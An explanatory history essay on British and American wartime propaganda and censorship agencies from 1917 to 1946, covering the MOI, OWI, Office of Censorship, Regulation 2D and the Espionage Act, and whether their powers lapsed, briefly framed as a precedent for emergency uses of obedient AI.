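# Wartime propaganda ministries in democracies, and whether their powers were given up after 1945

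## How democracies came to control information in wartime

During the Second World War, the governments of Britain and the United States ran agencies that shaped what the public heard about the war and withheld some information. Britain's Ministry of Information (MOI) opened in September 1939 and closed in March 1946. The United States divided the work between the Office of War Information (OWI), which handled publicity from June 1942, and the Office of Censorship, set up in December 1941, which examined mail and cables crossing the border and administered the codes that newspapers and radio stations agreed to follow. All three agencies closed within a year of Germany's surrender. Both countries had also set up similar agencies during the First World War and later closed them.

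This history bears on whether a democracy can adopt powerful tools for shaping opinion and later give them up. People now ask this about obedient AI, meaning AI that reliably does what its authorised controller tells it, without refusing on grounds of its own. In an emergency, a government might want such systems to write, target and screen messages, work that in 1918 took tens of thousands of volunteers, any of whom could decline. Nobody has yet seen a government adopt such a tool in a crisis and then give it up, so the wartime agencies are among the closer precedents.

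### Propaganda, censorship and emergency power

Propaganda is organised publicity by a government, meant to change what people believe, feel or do. It need not be false. Wartime officials usually preferred to say "information" or "publicity". The Committee on Public Information (1920), the main American propaganda agency of the First World War, explained in its official report that German use of the word "propaganda" had led people to associate it with lies and corruption. The committee described its own work as "educational and informative only", but its Four Minute Men fit the definition of propaganda. These volunteers, 75,000 by the committee's count, gave 755,190 short speeches for the war effort in 5,200 communities.

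Censorship is stopping or altering a message before it reaches its audience, whether by legal order or by agreement. The US Committee on Public Information had an office in New York that stopped the export of films giving "false or misleading impressions of American life". The War Trade Board, which licensed exports, agreed not to license any film without the committee's approval, and the committee had some films changed to suit the national cause. In the same report that describes this arrangement, the committee's chairman, George Creel, wrote that the committee "was not an agency of censorship". His claim is hard to reconcile with the film office's work, though it is closer to the truth for domestic newspapers.

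Creel relied on voluntary censorship of newspapers, a system in which editors and broadcasters check their own material against official guidance, while legal penalties exist for some disclosures. The guidance was a card of eighteen numbered requests, asking editors not to publish details such as troop routes, sailing times, convoys, minefields and coastal guns. Creel insisted that the card had no legal force. He was strictly right, but Congress had already provided for death or up to thirty years in prison for anyone who, in wartime, published military information intending it to reach the enemy. An editor who merely wanted a scoop did not have that intent, but the law still gave him reason to read the card carefully.

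An emergency power is a legal authority that a government may use only during a war or declared crisis. The U.S. Congress (1918) created one in May of that year. "When the United States is at war", the provision began, the Postmaster General could cut off the incoming mail of any person or firm he believed to be using the post in breach of the espionage law. He needed only evidence "satisfactory to him", and the provision did not mention a court. Postmasters were to send the letters back stamped as undeliverable under the Espionage Act.

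Government propaganda, voluntary press codes and emergency powers end in different ways. A government needs money for propaganda but seldom needs a law, so a legislature can end a publicity office's work by cutting off its funding. A voluntary code lasts as long as editors follow it. An emergency power remains law, even if unused, until the legislature repeals it or someone with authority decides that the emergency is over.

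### The agencies of the First World War

President Woodrow Wilson set up the American committee a week after the country entered the war. His two-paragraph *Executive Order 2594* (Wilson, 1917) named the Secretaries of State, War and the Navy as members and Creel, a journalist, as civilian chairman, but did not define the committee's duties or give it any power over the press. The committee grew into what the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Committee on Public Information* describes as the first large-scale propaganda agency of the U.S. government. At home, it issued some 6,000 news releases, 75 million pamphlets and an official daily newspaper. Abroad, American film exporters agreed to sell films to foreign cinemas only if the order included some propaganda, so a cinema owner in a neutral country who wanted Charlie Chaplin films also had to take films such as *Pershing's Crusaders*.

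Creel (1920), in *How We Advertised America*, called the campaign "a vast enterprise in salesmanship" and put its net cost to taxpayers at under five million dollars. He was defending an agency that Congress had just abolished, and his account is promotional. His counts of speeches and pamphlets are plausible as measures of output, but he has no comparable evidence for his claim that the campaign turned the United States from the most misunderstood nation into the most popular one.

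Britain improvised its propaganda organisation during the First World War. In September 1914 the government put Charles Masterman, a Liberal politician, in charge of a propaganda bureau at Wellington House in London, and he recruited 25 well-known authors to write for it. The bureau worked largely in secret, and most of Parliament did not know it existed. Other departments ran their own propaganda efforts with little coordination. After two critical reviews and several reorganisations, Prime Minister David Lloyd George brought most of the work together in February 1918 in a new Ministry of Information under Lord Beaverbrook, a newspaper owner. Critics in politics and the press saw this as an attempt by Lloyd George to control the papers. The ministry closed on 10 January 1919, sixty days after the Armistice, and control of propaganda went back to the Foreign Office.

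After the First World War, the public came to distrust propaganda. The British politician Arthur Ponsonby exposed many wartime atrocity stories as lies or exaggerations. One of the most notorious, that the Germans ran factories to boil down soldiers' corpses for oil and pig food, was false. But modern research has generally supported the Bryce report of 1915 on German killings in Belgium, which sceptics had doubted. People grew suspicious of atrocity stories in general, and during the Second World War this made them reluctant to believe accounts of Nazi persecution. In Germany, the former general Erich Ludendorff credited British propaganda with a large part in his country's defeat, and Adolf Hitler agreed. By the end of the 1920s, propaganda had a reputation for being both dishonest and extremely effective, so democratic governments had reason to want it even as they disowned it.

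### Four layers that can end separately

A government's wartime controls over information have four parts, which can end at different times or not at all: the organisation (staff, offices and budget), the legal power, the activity itself, and the stored capability to start again. The American record from 1917 to 1921 shows that these parts did not all end together.

According to the National Archives' *Records of the Committee on Public Information*, the committee ended its domestic activities after the Armistice of 11 November 1918, but its foreign work took longer to close. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes Edgar Sisson, the head of the committee's foreign section, who cabled closing orders to eighteen offices, from Copenhagen to Peking, on the first Sunday of February 1919. He gave the Russian and Siberian offices until 15 March. Committee staff produced a newsletter for Russia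 dated 17 March. The National Archives gives 30 June as the end of foreign operations.

By Creel's account, Congress "wiped out" the Committee on Public Information on 30 June 1919, in the middle of an orderly liquidation, and left nobody with authority to hire a clerk or move a bank balance. Wilson did not find the power to hand its records to the Council of National Defense until 21 August, the date of its formal abolition. Both dates fall within ten months of the Armistice. Creel believed that Congress wanted to stop him from publishing a final report, but the Government Printing Office published it in 1920.

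The laws were withdrawn much more slowly, and some stayed in force. In the United States, *An Act To punish acts of interference with the foreign relations* (1917), better known as the Espionage Act, had created two different kinds of offence. Section 1 dealt with obtaining or passing on national defence information, and it applied in peace as well as war. Section 3 applied only "when the United States is at war". It set a penalty of up to twenty years in prison for false statements meant to hinder the armed forces, attempts to cause disloyalty or mutiny in them, and obstruction of recruiting. The amendment of May 1918, usually called the Sedition Act, extended section 3 to cover "disloyal, profane, scurrilous, or abusive language" about the form of government, the Constitution, the forces, the flag or the uniform.

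The fighting ended in November 1918, but the United States remained legally at war, so its wartime powers did not lapse. The University of South Carolina (2021) notes that the government went on using the Sedition Act against so-called radicals. On 3 March 1921, almost 28 months after the Armistice, the U.S. Congress (1921) directed that wartime statutes should operate as if the war had ended that day, with several exceptions, including the Trading with the Enemy Act. The same resolution repealed the 1918 amendment and declared the original section 3 "revived and restored", but anyone who had already broken the harsher law could still be prosecuted.

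In that last repeal, Congress removed the ban on abusive language but expressly restored the narrower ban of 1917, which applies only in wartime and is still law. OpenJurist's *31 to 39. Repealed* traces section 3 through a reorganisation of the federal code in 1948 to what is now section 2388 of Title 18. The current text, in OpenJurist's *18 USC 2388*, follows the 1917 wording almost clause by clause.

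The Espionage Act's rules on defence information have stayed in use outside wartime. On 5 October 2026 federal prosecutors charged James Comey, a former director of the FBI, with two counts under the Act over a leak to *The New York Times* ten years earlier, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* (2026). His lawyers maintain his innocence. Later that month the FBI arrested a contractor who had provided services to the CIA. In the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026), a senior official described the alleged conduct as a grave violation of the same Act. Because both cases concern people accused of leaking secrets, rather than people jailed for insulting the flag, they are good evidence that the statute outlived its war but poor evidence that wartime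 censorship did.

Stored capability is the hardest layer to observe, because a government may have no reason to advertise it. Creel's committee left files, a report and a boastful book, and its only official successor was a liquidator. In that sense the United States stored little. But section 3 of the Espionage Act would come back into force in a new war without a new vote on speech. A single provision can therefore be a legal power in wartime and a stored capability in peacetime.

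Britain prepared to control wartime information through administrative planning. It had closed its propaganda ministry within sixty days in 1919, but in October 1935 officials began secret work on a new Ministry of Information under the Committee of Imperial Defence, which planned for future wars. They drew on the experience of 1914 to 1918 and considered what newer means of communication would allow. During the Munich crisis of 1938 they assembled 71 officials for a week's trial, which went so badly that the committee considered dropping the idea. Planning continued, and by the outbreak of war Britain had a standby plan, meaning orders, staff lists or premises kept ready in peacetime so that a wartime power can be revived at once. The new ministry was at work one day after Britain declared war in 1939.

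### From 1939 to 1946

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1939 | Parliament passes the first Emergency Powers (Defence) Act, which lets British ministers make the Defence Regulations; a second Act follows in May 1940 |
| 4 September 1939 | The MOI begins work |
| October 1939 | After press criticism, the British government moves news and censorship out of the MOI and announces a cut of a third in its staff |
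| April to June 1940 | The MOI regains news and censorship |
| July 1941 | Brendan Bracken becomes Minister of Information and stays until May 1945 |
| December 1941 | The United States enters the war, and President Franklin Roosevelt creates the Office of Censorship |
| June 1942 | Roosevelt creates the OWI |
| May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
| August 1945 | Japan surrenders, and the Office of Censorship ends its press and radio codes |
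| September 1945 | The OWI closes |
| 31 March 1946 | The MOI closes |
| April 1946 | Britain's Central Office of Information takes over some of the MOI's work |

The Ministry of Information took far longer to close than its predecessor, closing nearly eleven months after Germany's surrender. Bracken had wanted to close it as soon as the war ended. Henry Irving, a historian of the ministry, finds that some people wanted to keep its activities as a normal function of government, but that those activities still carried the stigma of "propaganda". He regards the Central Office of Information as a compromise. It gave other departments technical help with their publicity but could not start its own campaigns.

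## Britain's Ministry of Information and its hold on the press

The MOI had less power over the press than most people thought at the time. It could not order a newspaper to drop a story or force the Admiralty to release one. It did have money, skilled staff, a censorship system that editors agreed to obey and, for about a year, strong control over the BBC. The Home Secretary, not the Minister of Information, had the power to close a newspaper, and used it in January 1941. Closing the MOI would therefore not, by itself, affect the government's harshest power over the press.

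Sir Cyril Radcliffe, the ministry's Director-General in the later years of the war, wrote officials a survey of its work as the war was ending. It is the most useful inside account, though he was judging his own department and blames other departments for many of its troubles. He is also frank about its mistakes, including a two-year experiment in political censorship.

### What the ministry did

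Irving describes four jobs for the ministry: issuing official news, censoring information of military value, running publicity at home and abroad, and tracking public opinion. Its planners first imagined five divisions, but by the spring of 1939 they had sixteen, arranged in four groups. They had also combined news and censorship, hoping the two would work together, so reporters got their news from the same office that censored their stories.

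By 1944 the ministry had more than 7,000 staff, according to *Information at War* (2026), a Military History Matters review of a new history of the MOI. The ministry had its headquarters in Senate House, the University of London's building in Bloomsbury, and major centres in Buenos Aires, Cairo and Delhi.

At home, the ministry ran publicity campaigns for other departments. The Ministry of Information's *Centralised Publicity*, a chapter of Radcliffe's survey, describes how this worked. Departments handled their own small-scale publicity, but one that wanted to pay for advertisements, posters or exhibitions had to work out a plan with the MOI. If the MOI thought a campaign would help, it asked the Treasury for the money. This gave it a real veto, and after 1941 its experts rejected or cut back many proposals. The Ministry of Food and the National Savings movement stayed outside the system,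 and the Ministry of Fuel and Power tried and failed to leave it in 1942. The MOI held several thousand poster sites, but it had no legal right to newspaper space and had to buy it at a slight discount.

The ministry had an easier time with cinemas, which agreed to show a five-minute ministry film every week for free. In 1942 this became a fifteen-minute film every month. Mobile projectors took other films to places without a cinema. In the Ministry of Information's *Films*, Radcliffe says that about a third of these extra shows were held in factories, during breaks, and describes a scheme to give country villages six shows a year. Most of the ministry's own productions were documentaries, partly because a parliamentary committee had objected when the ministry put public money into a commercial feature. That feature earned the Treasury £100,000, though Radcliffe thought it extremely poor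 propaganda. The ministry still helped with some features, including Laurence Olivier's *Henry V*. Military History Matters points out that very few people who saw such films knew the ministry had any part in them.

Regional offices promoted national campaigns and monitored the local press. The Ministry of Information's *Press and Censorship* describes one office that hired the secretary of the local journalists' union as its press officer in November 1939 and sent officials summaries of the area's newspapers two or three times a week. A Home Intelligence unit in London compiled weekly reports on the public's mood.

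### The failures of 1939 and 1940

A week after the ministry opened, the War Office told it to recall the news that British troops had arrived in France, which the government had agreed to confirm. According to the School of Advanced Study's *World War II began 75 years ago with censorship chaos* (2014), the censors had begun to receive colourful reports of soldiers taking part in bayonet charges and of crowds greeting them with flowers, and the War Office was afraid that something more important would slip out.

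By then Leslie Hore-Belisha, the War Secretary, had contacted the Home Office directly. According to the History of Government blog's *Chaos and censorship* (2014), an unnamed senior official there decided to have the police seize every newspaper. Officers went to newspaper offices and wholesalers across Britain, put roadblocks in Fleet Street and stopped newspaper trains on their way out of London. The MOI pleaded with the War Office to relent. In the early hours of 12 September, the MOI's French counterpart released further details about the same troops. The War Office then gave way, and the ban ended at 2.55 a.m.

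Military History Matters blames the MOI for calling in the police, but according to the blog's more detailed account, the Home Office made the decision. The Home Secretary, Sir John Anderson, had not approved it himself. He told MPs that a delay of even a few minutes to seek his authority might have been too long (Hansard, 1939).

According to The Conversation's *World War II began 75 years ago with censorship chaos*, editors accused the MOI of acting in a "true Gestapo manner", and more than half the public thought censorship was too tight in a poll for the government. Lord Camrose, a newspaper owner advising the minister, proposed taking news and censorship away from the ministry. From October 1939, a separate Press and Censorship Bureau handled both under the Home Secretary. In the Ministry of Information's *News*, Radcliffe calls the separate bureau the logical plan because nobody could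 misunderstand its purpose.

The arrangement lasted until the following spring. The government gave both functions back to the ministry mainly because Sir John Reith, who had built up the BBC and became the second Minister of Information at the start of 1940, believed it could do useful work in news. In May the ministry's leaders met to discuss putting a new principle into force. Departments were to give official news to the press and the BBC only through the ministry, according to the minutes (Ministry of Information, *Policy Committee*, 1940).

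### Why departments kept control of their own news

The Ministry of Information (MOI) was the only channel for official news, but it had little influence over that news. The Air Ministry, the Admiralty and other departments wrote their own announcements and decided when to release them, and the MOI handed them out. The ministry was responsible for news that it could neither change nor demand, and Radcliffe called it "a sort of official pump except that we lacked a handle". Reporters found the arrangement convenient because they could collect the day's official news in one building.

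Centralising official news was difficult partly for constitutional reasons. Each minister answered to Parliament for a department and so had the right to decide what it said in public. The government would have had to transfer this right from every other minister to the Minister of Information, who was not even a member of the War Cabinet. Radcliffe thought this too radical for any year of the war. Journalists would also have trusted a report of an air raid less if it came from the MOI than if it came from the Air Ministry.

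Political reporters had their own reasons to resist centralisation, since they relied on private access to ministers and feared losing their special position once the MOI's news division gave other correspondents an organised way to reach government representatives. Neville Chamberlain, Prime Minister until May 1940, assured Parliament that every department could go on briefing the press as it liked. Departments soon decided to keep most of their press staff in their own offices, and their representatives at the MOI lost authority. Reith had placed two senior men in the Air Ministry and the Admiralty to speak for the MOI, but they had little effect on the flow of news.

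In the summer of 1941 the MOI asked the War Cabinet either to let it alter other departments' news or to stop holding it responsible for that news. The War Cabinet left the departments in control of their news. A paper by Winston Churchill, now Prime Minister, gave the MOI the duty of "pruning" and supplementing what they issued, but Radcliffe saw no practical way to do this. The ministry gave up trying to shape domestic news and concentrated on distributing it well. It had more influence overseas, because it controlled distribution there and could ask departments to warn it of important announcements.

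Brendan Bracken, who had worked in newspaper publishing, became minister in July 1941, just after this defeat. He was the fourth in two years. He took a more conciliatory line with editors than his predecessors and urged the department to stop lecturing the public. Its campaigns relied less on commands and more on comedy and people's good sense. A government audit in 1944 praised its "thoroughness and solidity". Yet Irving finds that the ministry's structure in 1945 looked remarkably like the one planners had drawn up in 1939. If so, reorganisation explains little of the improvement, and better staff and more modest claims probably explain more.

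### The BBC

Before the war the BBC was an independent corporation under a royal charter, with a board of governors. The Postmaster General had some powers over it but no responsibility for what it broadcast. On 5 September 1939 the government transferred several of those powers to the Minister of Information, according to Hansard (1941).

The government also removed most of the BBC's governors or obtained their resignations, keeping only the chairman and the director general in charge. As Radcliffe explains in the Ministry of Information's *Relations with the B.B.C*, officials expected bombing to wreck ordinary communications and leave radio as the only national means of reaching the public. They thought a full board would get in the way.

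The MOI's control peaked in the year after France fell. The BBC's chairman wrote to the minister, Duff Cooper, promising to accept his directions on everything related to the war effort. Cooper occasionally used this power. In the most extreme case Radcliffe could recall, Cooper forced the BBC to put on a speaker it did not want, with a script it thought might be libellous. Ryan (1940), a BBC official who liaised with the ministry, complained in June that the news editor could not use his own judgement and that the fear of mistakes was making the bulletins lifeless. Around the end of the year the ministry appointed two advisers to the BBC, Ryan for home affairs and the diplomat Ivone Kirkpatrick for foreign affairs.

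Cooper then reversed the trend, apparently unintentionally. In the spring of 1941 he restored the BBC's full board of governors, probably to answer complaints in Parliament about the BBC's output. But governors responsible for policy were bound to want control over it, and the new board strengthened the BBC's independence. Churchill's paper that summer made the MOI responsible for editing BBC news. The ministry never tried to do this, because it would have had to duplicate the BBC's newsroom.

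Under Bracken, the ministry left domestic programmes to the BBC, apart from an occasional word from the minister himself. In public he claimed more authority, telling MPs in October 1941 that the governors had always accepted government control of BBC policy on the war effort, news and propaganda (Hansard, 1941). The BBC never withdrew its chairman's promise of 1940. The government therefore kept its claim to control the BBC but mostly chose not to enforce it at home.

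A secret body, the Political Warfare Executive, controlled the policy and content of broadcasts to Germany and occupied Europe, while the BBC supplied the engineers and administrators. Kirkpatrick moved into the BBC to run these broadcasts as the executive's agent. The executive also controlled "black" stations, whose British origin was kept secret. As the Allies liberated each country in 1944 and 1945, the executive gave up its control of broadcasts there. The BBC then acknowledged only that the MOI had a "special interest" in them, which entitled the ministry to discuss policy but not to dictate it.

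The MOI also supplied most of the BBC's money. Overseas services had grown far beyond what listeners' licences could pay for, so from 1940 the Treasury financed the BBC by a grant that the ministry recommended. Before the war in Europe ended, the grant had reached £8–9 million a year, while licences brought in £4–5 million. Radcliffe insists that the ministry checked only the finances, but the arrangement was still unusual for a broadcaster trying hard to look independent.

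### How press censorship worked

Newspapers worked from a book of Defence Notices, which listed subjects the government asked editors not to publish stories about without first consulting the censors. Officials had written the original list without involving the press, and it was so long that it "covered most activities known to man", as Radcliffe puts it in the Ministry of Information's *Censorship*. Before the end of 1939 they revised it in meetings with newspaper representatives.

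Defence Regulation 3 made it an offence to publish, without official permission, information likely to be of substantial use to the enemy. An editor with a story about, say, damage to a dockyard could send it to the censor, who might pass it, cut it or stop it. A censor who passed the story stamped it, and the stamp protected the newspaper from prosecution under the regulation. Ignoring the censor was not itself a crime, so the editor could print the story without submitting it, or even after the censor had stopped it, but the newspaper then risked prosecution under Regulation 3.

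The government brought no more than half a dozen such prosecutions during the war. After the first months, Radcliffe says, editors almost never defied the censor deliberately. They had good reasons to cooperate. The stamp relieved them of a legal risk, and a central censor could hold every paper to the same rule, so none lost a story to a less scrupulous rival. Everyone also understood that widespread defiance would have led the government to make censorship compulsory.

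Radcliffe makes a stronger claim, that no regulation allowing the government to ban a piece of news was ever "operative". But on 20 September 1939 Sir Edward Grigg, answering for the ministry in the Commons, cited a second power besides Regulation 3. He said that Regulation 39B allowed the government to make orders preventing or restricting the publication of matters that might harm the country's defence (Hansard 1939). Radcliffe may have chosen "operative" with care, because such a power has no effect until the government makes an order. The government also cut back the regulations on propaganda after MPs attacked them that October. Radcliffe's claim fairly describes how the system normally worked, but it does not cover everything the law allowed in the first weeks, when police were in any case seizing newspapers.

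The censors censored only facts, not opinions. They did not consider whether a report was true, whether it would depress readers or whether German propagandists could use it. Radcliffe argued that if a censor stopped everything that might encourage the enemy, people would read only good news and soon stop believing it. Other ministers constantly pressed the censors to go further. On security, though, the armed services had the last word. Their intelligence officers tended to see danger in every detail, and the censors could argue for release but could not overrule them.

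The ministry had gentler ways to influence editors on matters outside security. It sent "Private and Confidential" letters asking them to leave out particular items in the public interest, and they usually agreed. It repeatedly asked them not to print the text of leaflets that British aircraft were dropping over Germany, where anyone could pick them up. MOI officials had such doubts about this request that they had the Foreign Secretary sign it. They also circulated confidential background notes, some of which suggested a line for editors to take. Radcliffe found these useful but far from always effective.

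Censorship was compulsory for journalists writing for newspapers abroad. Censors read every press cable leaving the country and picked press material out of the post. At first they applied the same security rules as at home. In March 1942, after correspondents, mostly Australian, had sent home hostile and inaccurate reports about Britain, the government announced that censors could also stop messages likely to cause serious disharmony with allies or friendly countries.

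Radcliffe calls this political censorship and says it was a mistake. He had expected the censors to use the power only in outrageous cases. The Foreign Office wanted them to block whole subjects, including discussion of Admiral Darlan's regime in French North Africa. Darlan had collaborated with Germany, but the Allies had accepted his regime. After two years of quarrels, the MOI told the Foreign Office in April 1944 that it would stop using the power. The Foreign Office never formally agreed, and Radcliffe could not recall any public announcement. Officials abandoned the power more than a year before the war ended, chiefly because they could not make it work.

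Censorship went beyond security at least one other time, though he describes this as the only case. Ministry of Information papers list a periodical, the *New Times and Ethiopia News*, which the government had barred from export because the Foreign Office thought it was harming relations with Italy. Officials lifted the ban in June 1940, once Italy had entered the war.

### Regulation 2D and the *Daily Worker*

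The censors' restraint about opinion did not bind the Home Secretary, John Anderson. In May 1940 the government made two regulations against publications that opposed the war. Anderson announced the first, Regulation 2C, on 9 May, in a statement reprinted in the World Socialist Movement's *The New Defence Regulations*. The regulation allowed him to warn anyone who systematically published matter "calculated to foment opposition" to the war. If the person continued, the Attorney General could approve a prosecution, and a conviction could bring seven years in prison. But the accused would get a trial, and would be acquitted if he could prove that he had neither intended to stir up opposition nor had reason to expect it.

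Regulation 2D followed three weeks later and removed the need for a trial. If the Home Secretary was satisfied that a newspaper was systematically publishing such matter, he could ban it by order. Nobody could then print or distribute it, even under a new name. He did not have to warn the newspaper first, and it could not appeal to a court. A companion regulation let him seize its presses.

Sydney Silverman, a Labour MP, asked the Commons to annul these rules in July 1940. According to Hansard's *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act, 1939*, he argued that the Home Secretary already had ample powers and had become the sole judge in his own case. Another MP, Wilfrid Roberts, thought the threat of the powers mattered more than their use. He said the editor of a small local paper would not know whether he dared report a town councillor's remarks. The government won by 98 votes to 60, a narrow result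 for a coalition with a huge majority.

The following January, Herbert Morrison, who had replaced Anderson, used Regulation 2D to ban the *Daily Worker*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and *The Week*, a newsletter with similar politics. He told MPs that since September 1939 the *Daily Worker* had consistently told readers that they had nothing to gain from victory and were suffering for the sake of profiteers (Hansard, *Daily Worker and The Week (Suppression)*). He did not point to any particular article. Anderson had warned the paper in July 1940, and it had not changed.

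A week later Aneurin Bevan, a Labour MP who supported the war and detested the *Daily Worker*'s line, challenged the ban in a debate reported by Hansard. He asked for evidence that the paper had weakened anyone's morale, since the country had endured months of bombing while it was on sale and candidates who opposed the war had lost badly at by-elections. He argued that Morrison should prosecute the paper if it had broken the law, and that silencing it would only send its arguments into private conversations, where nobody could answer them.

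Morrison did not claim that the paper had already done serious damage, but said it would be foolish to wait until it had. The procedure under Regulation 2C could take two to four months, he argued, and even after a conviction the owners could find another press and start again. Bevan replied that, since an invasion might come at any moment, this reasoning would always favour using the quicker power. Morrison said only that it would depend on the case. He also repeated a government promise that such powers would end with victory. The Commons rejected Bevan's motion by 323 votes to 6 and approved the ban by 297 to 11.

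Morrison's complaint about delay is less convincing because the government had not tried the slower route. In February he confirmed that nobody had ever received a warning under Regulation 2C (Hansard, 1941). His department also refused to let banned newspapers appeal to the courts. Its junior minister explained that the Commons ought to have an early chance to approve or disapprove, and could not do so while judges were considering a case (Hansard, 1941).

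The original reason for the ban weakened in June 1941, when Germany invaded the Soviet Union and British Communists began to support the war. Morrison kept the ban in place, telling MPs in July that the government would not relax a safeguard at such a critical time (Hansard, 1941). The *Daily Worker* did not reappear until 7 September 1942, more than a year after the party had stopped opposing the war. Ellison (2022), in *Lifting the ban on the Daily Worker*, credits popular pressure for its return, though he was writing in the newspaper's successor. Morrison said he had wanted to see the Communists drop their opposition for a substantial period first.

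### The threat to the *Daily Mirror*

The *Daily Mirror* was a much bigger target. It sold about 1.9 million copies a day and supported the war, but it attacked the generals and ministers running it. On 6 March 1942 it printed a cartoon by Philip Zec of a sailor clinging to wreckage, with a caption saying that the price of petrol had gone up by a penny. The *Mirror*'s staff thought it patriotic, and many readers took it as an attack on people who wasted petrol, but the Cabinet thought it accused the government of letting sailors die for oil company profits. Singapore had fallen three weeks earlier, and Churchill, already furious about the paper's coverage, wanted to close it, Hodgson recounts in *It Makes Me Spit*.

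Morrison called in the *Daily Mirror*'s editor and a director and reminded them of what had happened to the *Daily Worker*. On 19 March he repeated the warning in Parliament. His statement, recorded in Hansard as *Daily Mirror (Cartoon)*, stretched Regulation 2D a long way. He said that it covered writing likely to spread despair and defeatism, even if the writer had no wish to harm the war effort. In 1941 he had condemned a newspaper for its "deliberate purpose", but he now treated recklessness as enough, and he still made the judgement himself.

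Most national newspapers had accepted the ban on the *Daily Worker*, but many of them defended the *Mirror*. The *Manchester Guardian*, which had said in 1941 that the country could well spare the Communist paper, now accused Morrison of "carrying authoritarianism too far". *The Times* accepted that the government had the right to suppress publications but warned that restricting opinion could do grave harm in wartime. A Ministry of Information opinion report found that most of the public thought the *Mirror* deserved the rebuke, though few read the cartoon as Morrison did.

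By the end of April the threat had receded, and the *Mirror* went on publishing. Morrison never made an order against it, so it would have had nothing to appeal against even if it had had a right of appeal. Roberts had predicted in 1940 that Regulation 2D would work mainly by threat, although he had expected small local papers to be affected first.

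## The American Office of War Information and Office of Censorship

Byron Price, a senior editor at the Associated Press news agency, ran the US Office of Censorship, and Elmer Davis, a radio news commentator, ran the Office of War Information (OWI). Both answered to President Roosevelt, and neither could give orders to the other. Davis had a broad mandate, but he struggled to get news from the army and navy. Price could stop any letter or cable that crossed the border, but he could only ask American newspapers to hold back a story, which nearly all of them did.

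### Why the United States had two agencies

Censorship came first because the armed forces had already planned it. According to the National Archives' *Records of the Office of Censorship*, a joint army and navy board began work on it in September 1939. In June 1941 Roosevelt approved the board's plan, under which the navy would censor cables and radio messages, the army would censor mail and telegrams, and a civilian would direct both. The government had no such plan for publicity. In early 1942 several offices were producing it at once, and people complained of too much information, too little information, and contradictory information.

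Journalists also remembered George Creel's committee in the First World War, which had combined propaganda and censorship. *Wartime Censorship of Press and Radio* (Summers, 1942) reprints an article by James Butler, a trade-press reporter, who wrote that Creel's office had supplied plenty of copy, whereas Price dealt only with "the negative function". Price opposed any merger with the OWI because he thought a merger would keep the public from getting truthful news of the war.

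In February 1942 the Office of Facts and Figures, one of the publicity offices that later became part of the Office of War Information, began clearing the speeches of Cabinet members. Around the same time, a Democratic senator went on the radio in California to calm fears of Japanese invasion and sabotage. Leland Ford, a Republican congressman, asked for airtime to give the other side. Ford said he got the time but then learned he could speak only if the Office of Facts and Figures cleared his text. If his account is right, a publicity office could veto a government critic's broadcast without involving a censor.

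The separation was never complete. In the order creating the OWI, Roosevelt told Davis and Price to work together on releasing all information that would not help the enemy. In a joint 1943 booklet explaining their jobs, Price wrote that his office did not issue news. McDaniel (1972), in *The War on Words*, is sceptical, because the office put out press releases almost daily. Many of them were speeches in which Price defended censorship.

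### What Elmer Davis could order

Roosevelt created the OWI by Executive Order 9182 on 13 June 1942, merging the Office of Facts and Figures, the Office of Government Reports, most of another information division and the foreign information work of the Coordinator of Information, an intelligence agency. In a guide to the OWI's records, University Publications of America (1986) calls the OWI the country's official propaganda agency of the Second World War. The order does not use the word "propaganda" and refers to people's right "to be truthfully informed about the common war effort".

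Davis had more formal power than any British Minister of Information. He could issue directives on war information that bound every federal department, decide which kinds of announcement needed his approval, and shut down any department's publicity that he thought wasteful. Departments needed his approval for every radio programme and film they sponsored. They also had to give him the information he needed for his work, which the British ministry never had the right to demand.

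The same order limited Davis's authority. Each department could still publicize its own activities if it followed OWI policy, and the Secretaries of State, War and the Navy had representatives on the committee that set that policy. Another agency handled information for Latin America. Davis also had to act consistently with the President's own information policies, so a general or admiral who disagreed with him could appeal to Roosevelt.

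Military secrecy was the biggest difficulty. Davis wanted to tell the public about defeats as well as victories, but the army and navy decided which facts were safe to release. In August 1942 the Japanese sank three American heavy cruisers in one night near Guadalcanal, and the navy did not announce the losses until October. Davis could press for earlier release, but he could not judge for himself whether the enemy already knew. The War and Navy Departments did not answer to Price either, and under his codes they were the official sources whose permission an editor needed. In practice, Davis had much the same problem as the Ministry of Information in London, despite his stronger legal position.

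He was still losing such arguments in 1945. According to the Cold War Radio Museum, he clashed with General Dwight Eisenhower that May, and the new president, Harry Truman, rebuked him. Leon Gavin, a Republican congressman, had a newspaper column about the quarrel printed in the Congressional Record. Gavin told the House that members would have a "grand opportunity" when they took up the agency's appropriation, which he put at $50 million.

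### Publicity at home and abroad

The OWI had a Domestic Branch and an Overseas Branch. At home it depended heavily on private companies. In an August 1945 statement (Truman Library, 1945), Truman thanked the press, radio, film and advertising industries for their "generous contribution" in telling Americans about government programmes. The OWI gave these companies themes, scripts and facts to present to their audiences. It also made its own radio series, such as *This Is Our Enemy*, and sent photographers to record aircraft factories and women at work.

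In April 1943 several writers resigned from the Office of War Information and told the press that "high-pressure promoters" who preferred salesmanship to honest information had taken over. Republicans in Congress complained that the office's Domestic Branch was campaigning for Roosevelt, and later that year Congress cut most of the branch's funding.

The Overseas Branch lasted longer and caused less controversy at home. Its core was the Foreign Information Service, which in February 1942 had begun the broadcasts later known as the Voice of America, using transmitters borrowed from commercial networks. Until then, the government had relied on private companies to broadcast to Europe by shortwave radio, and had sent them daily directives on what to mention, play up or leave out.

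These directives did not always work as intended. When American troops landed in Northern Ireland in January 1942, the White House announced it and the news agencies carried it. CBS broadcast the story in German within fifteen minutes. According to Summers's collection, three stations that carried NBC's programmes did not report the landing for a day, because NBC thought the censorship code forbade any mention of troop movements without specific permission and no directive had arrived. The government missed a propaganda success because NBC was too obedient. Under the OWI, the government could write and broadcast such news itself.

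The Overseas Branch of the Office of War Information (OWI) aimed most of its work at foreign audiences rather than Americans. It dropped about 180 million leaflets on Japan, more than half of them in the summer of 1945. It also gave away soap printed with an invitation to "wash off the Nazi dirt". Psychological warfare teams worked alongside the armies. The Voice of America outlived the OWI, and the government found foreign broadcasting the easiest part of the OWI's work to justify in peacetime.

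### Reviewing Hollywood's scripts

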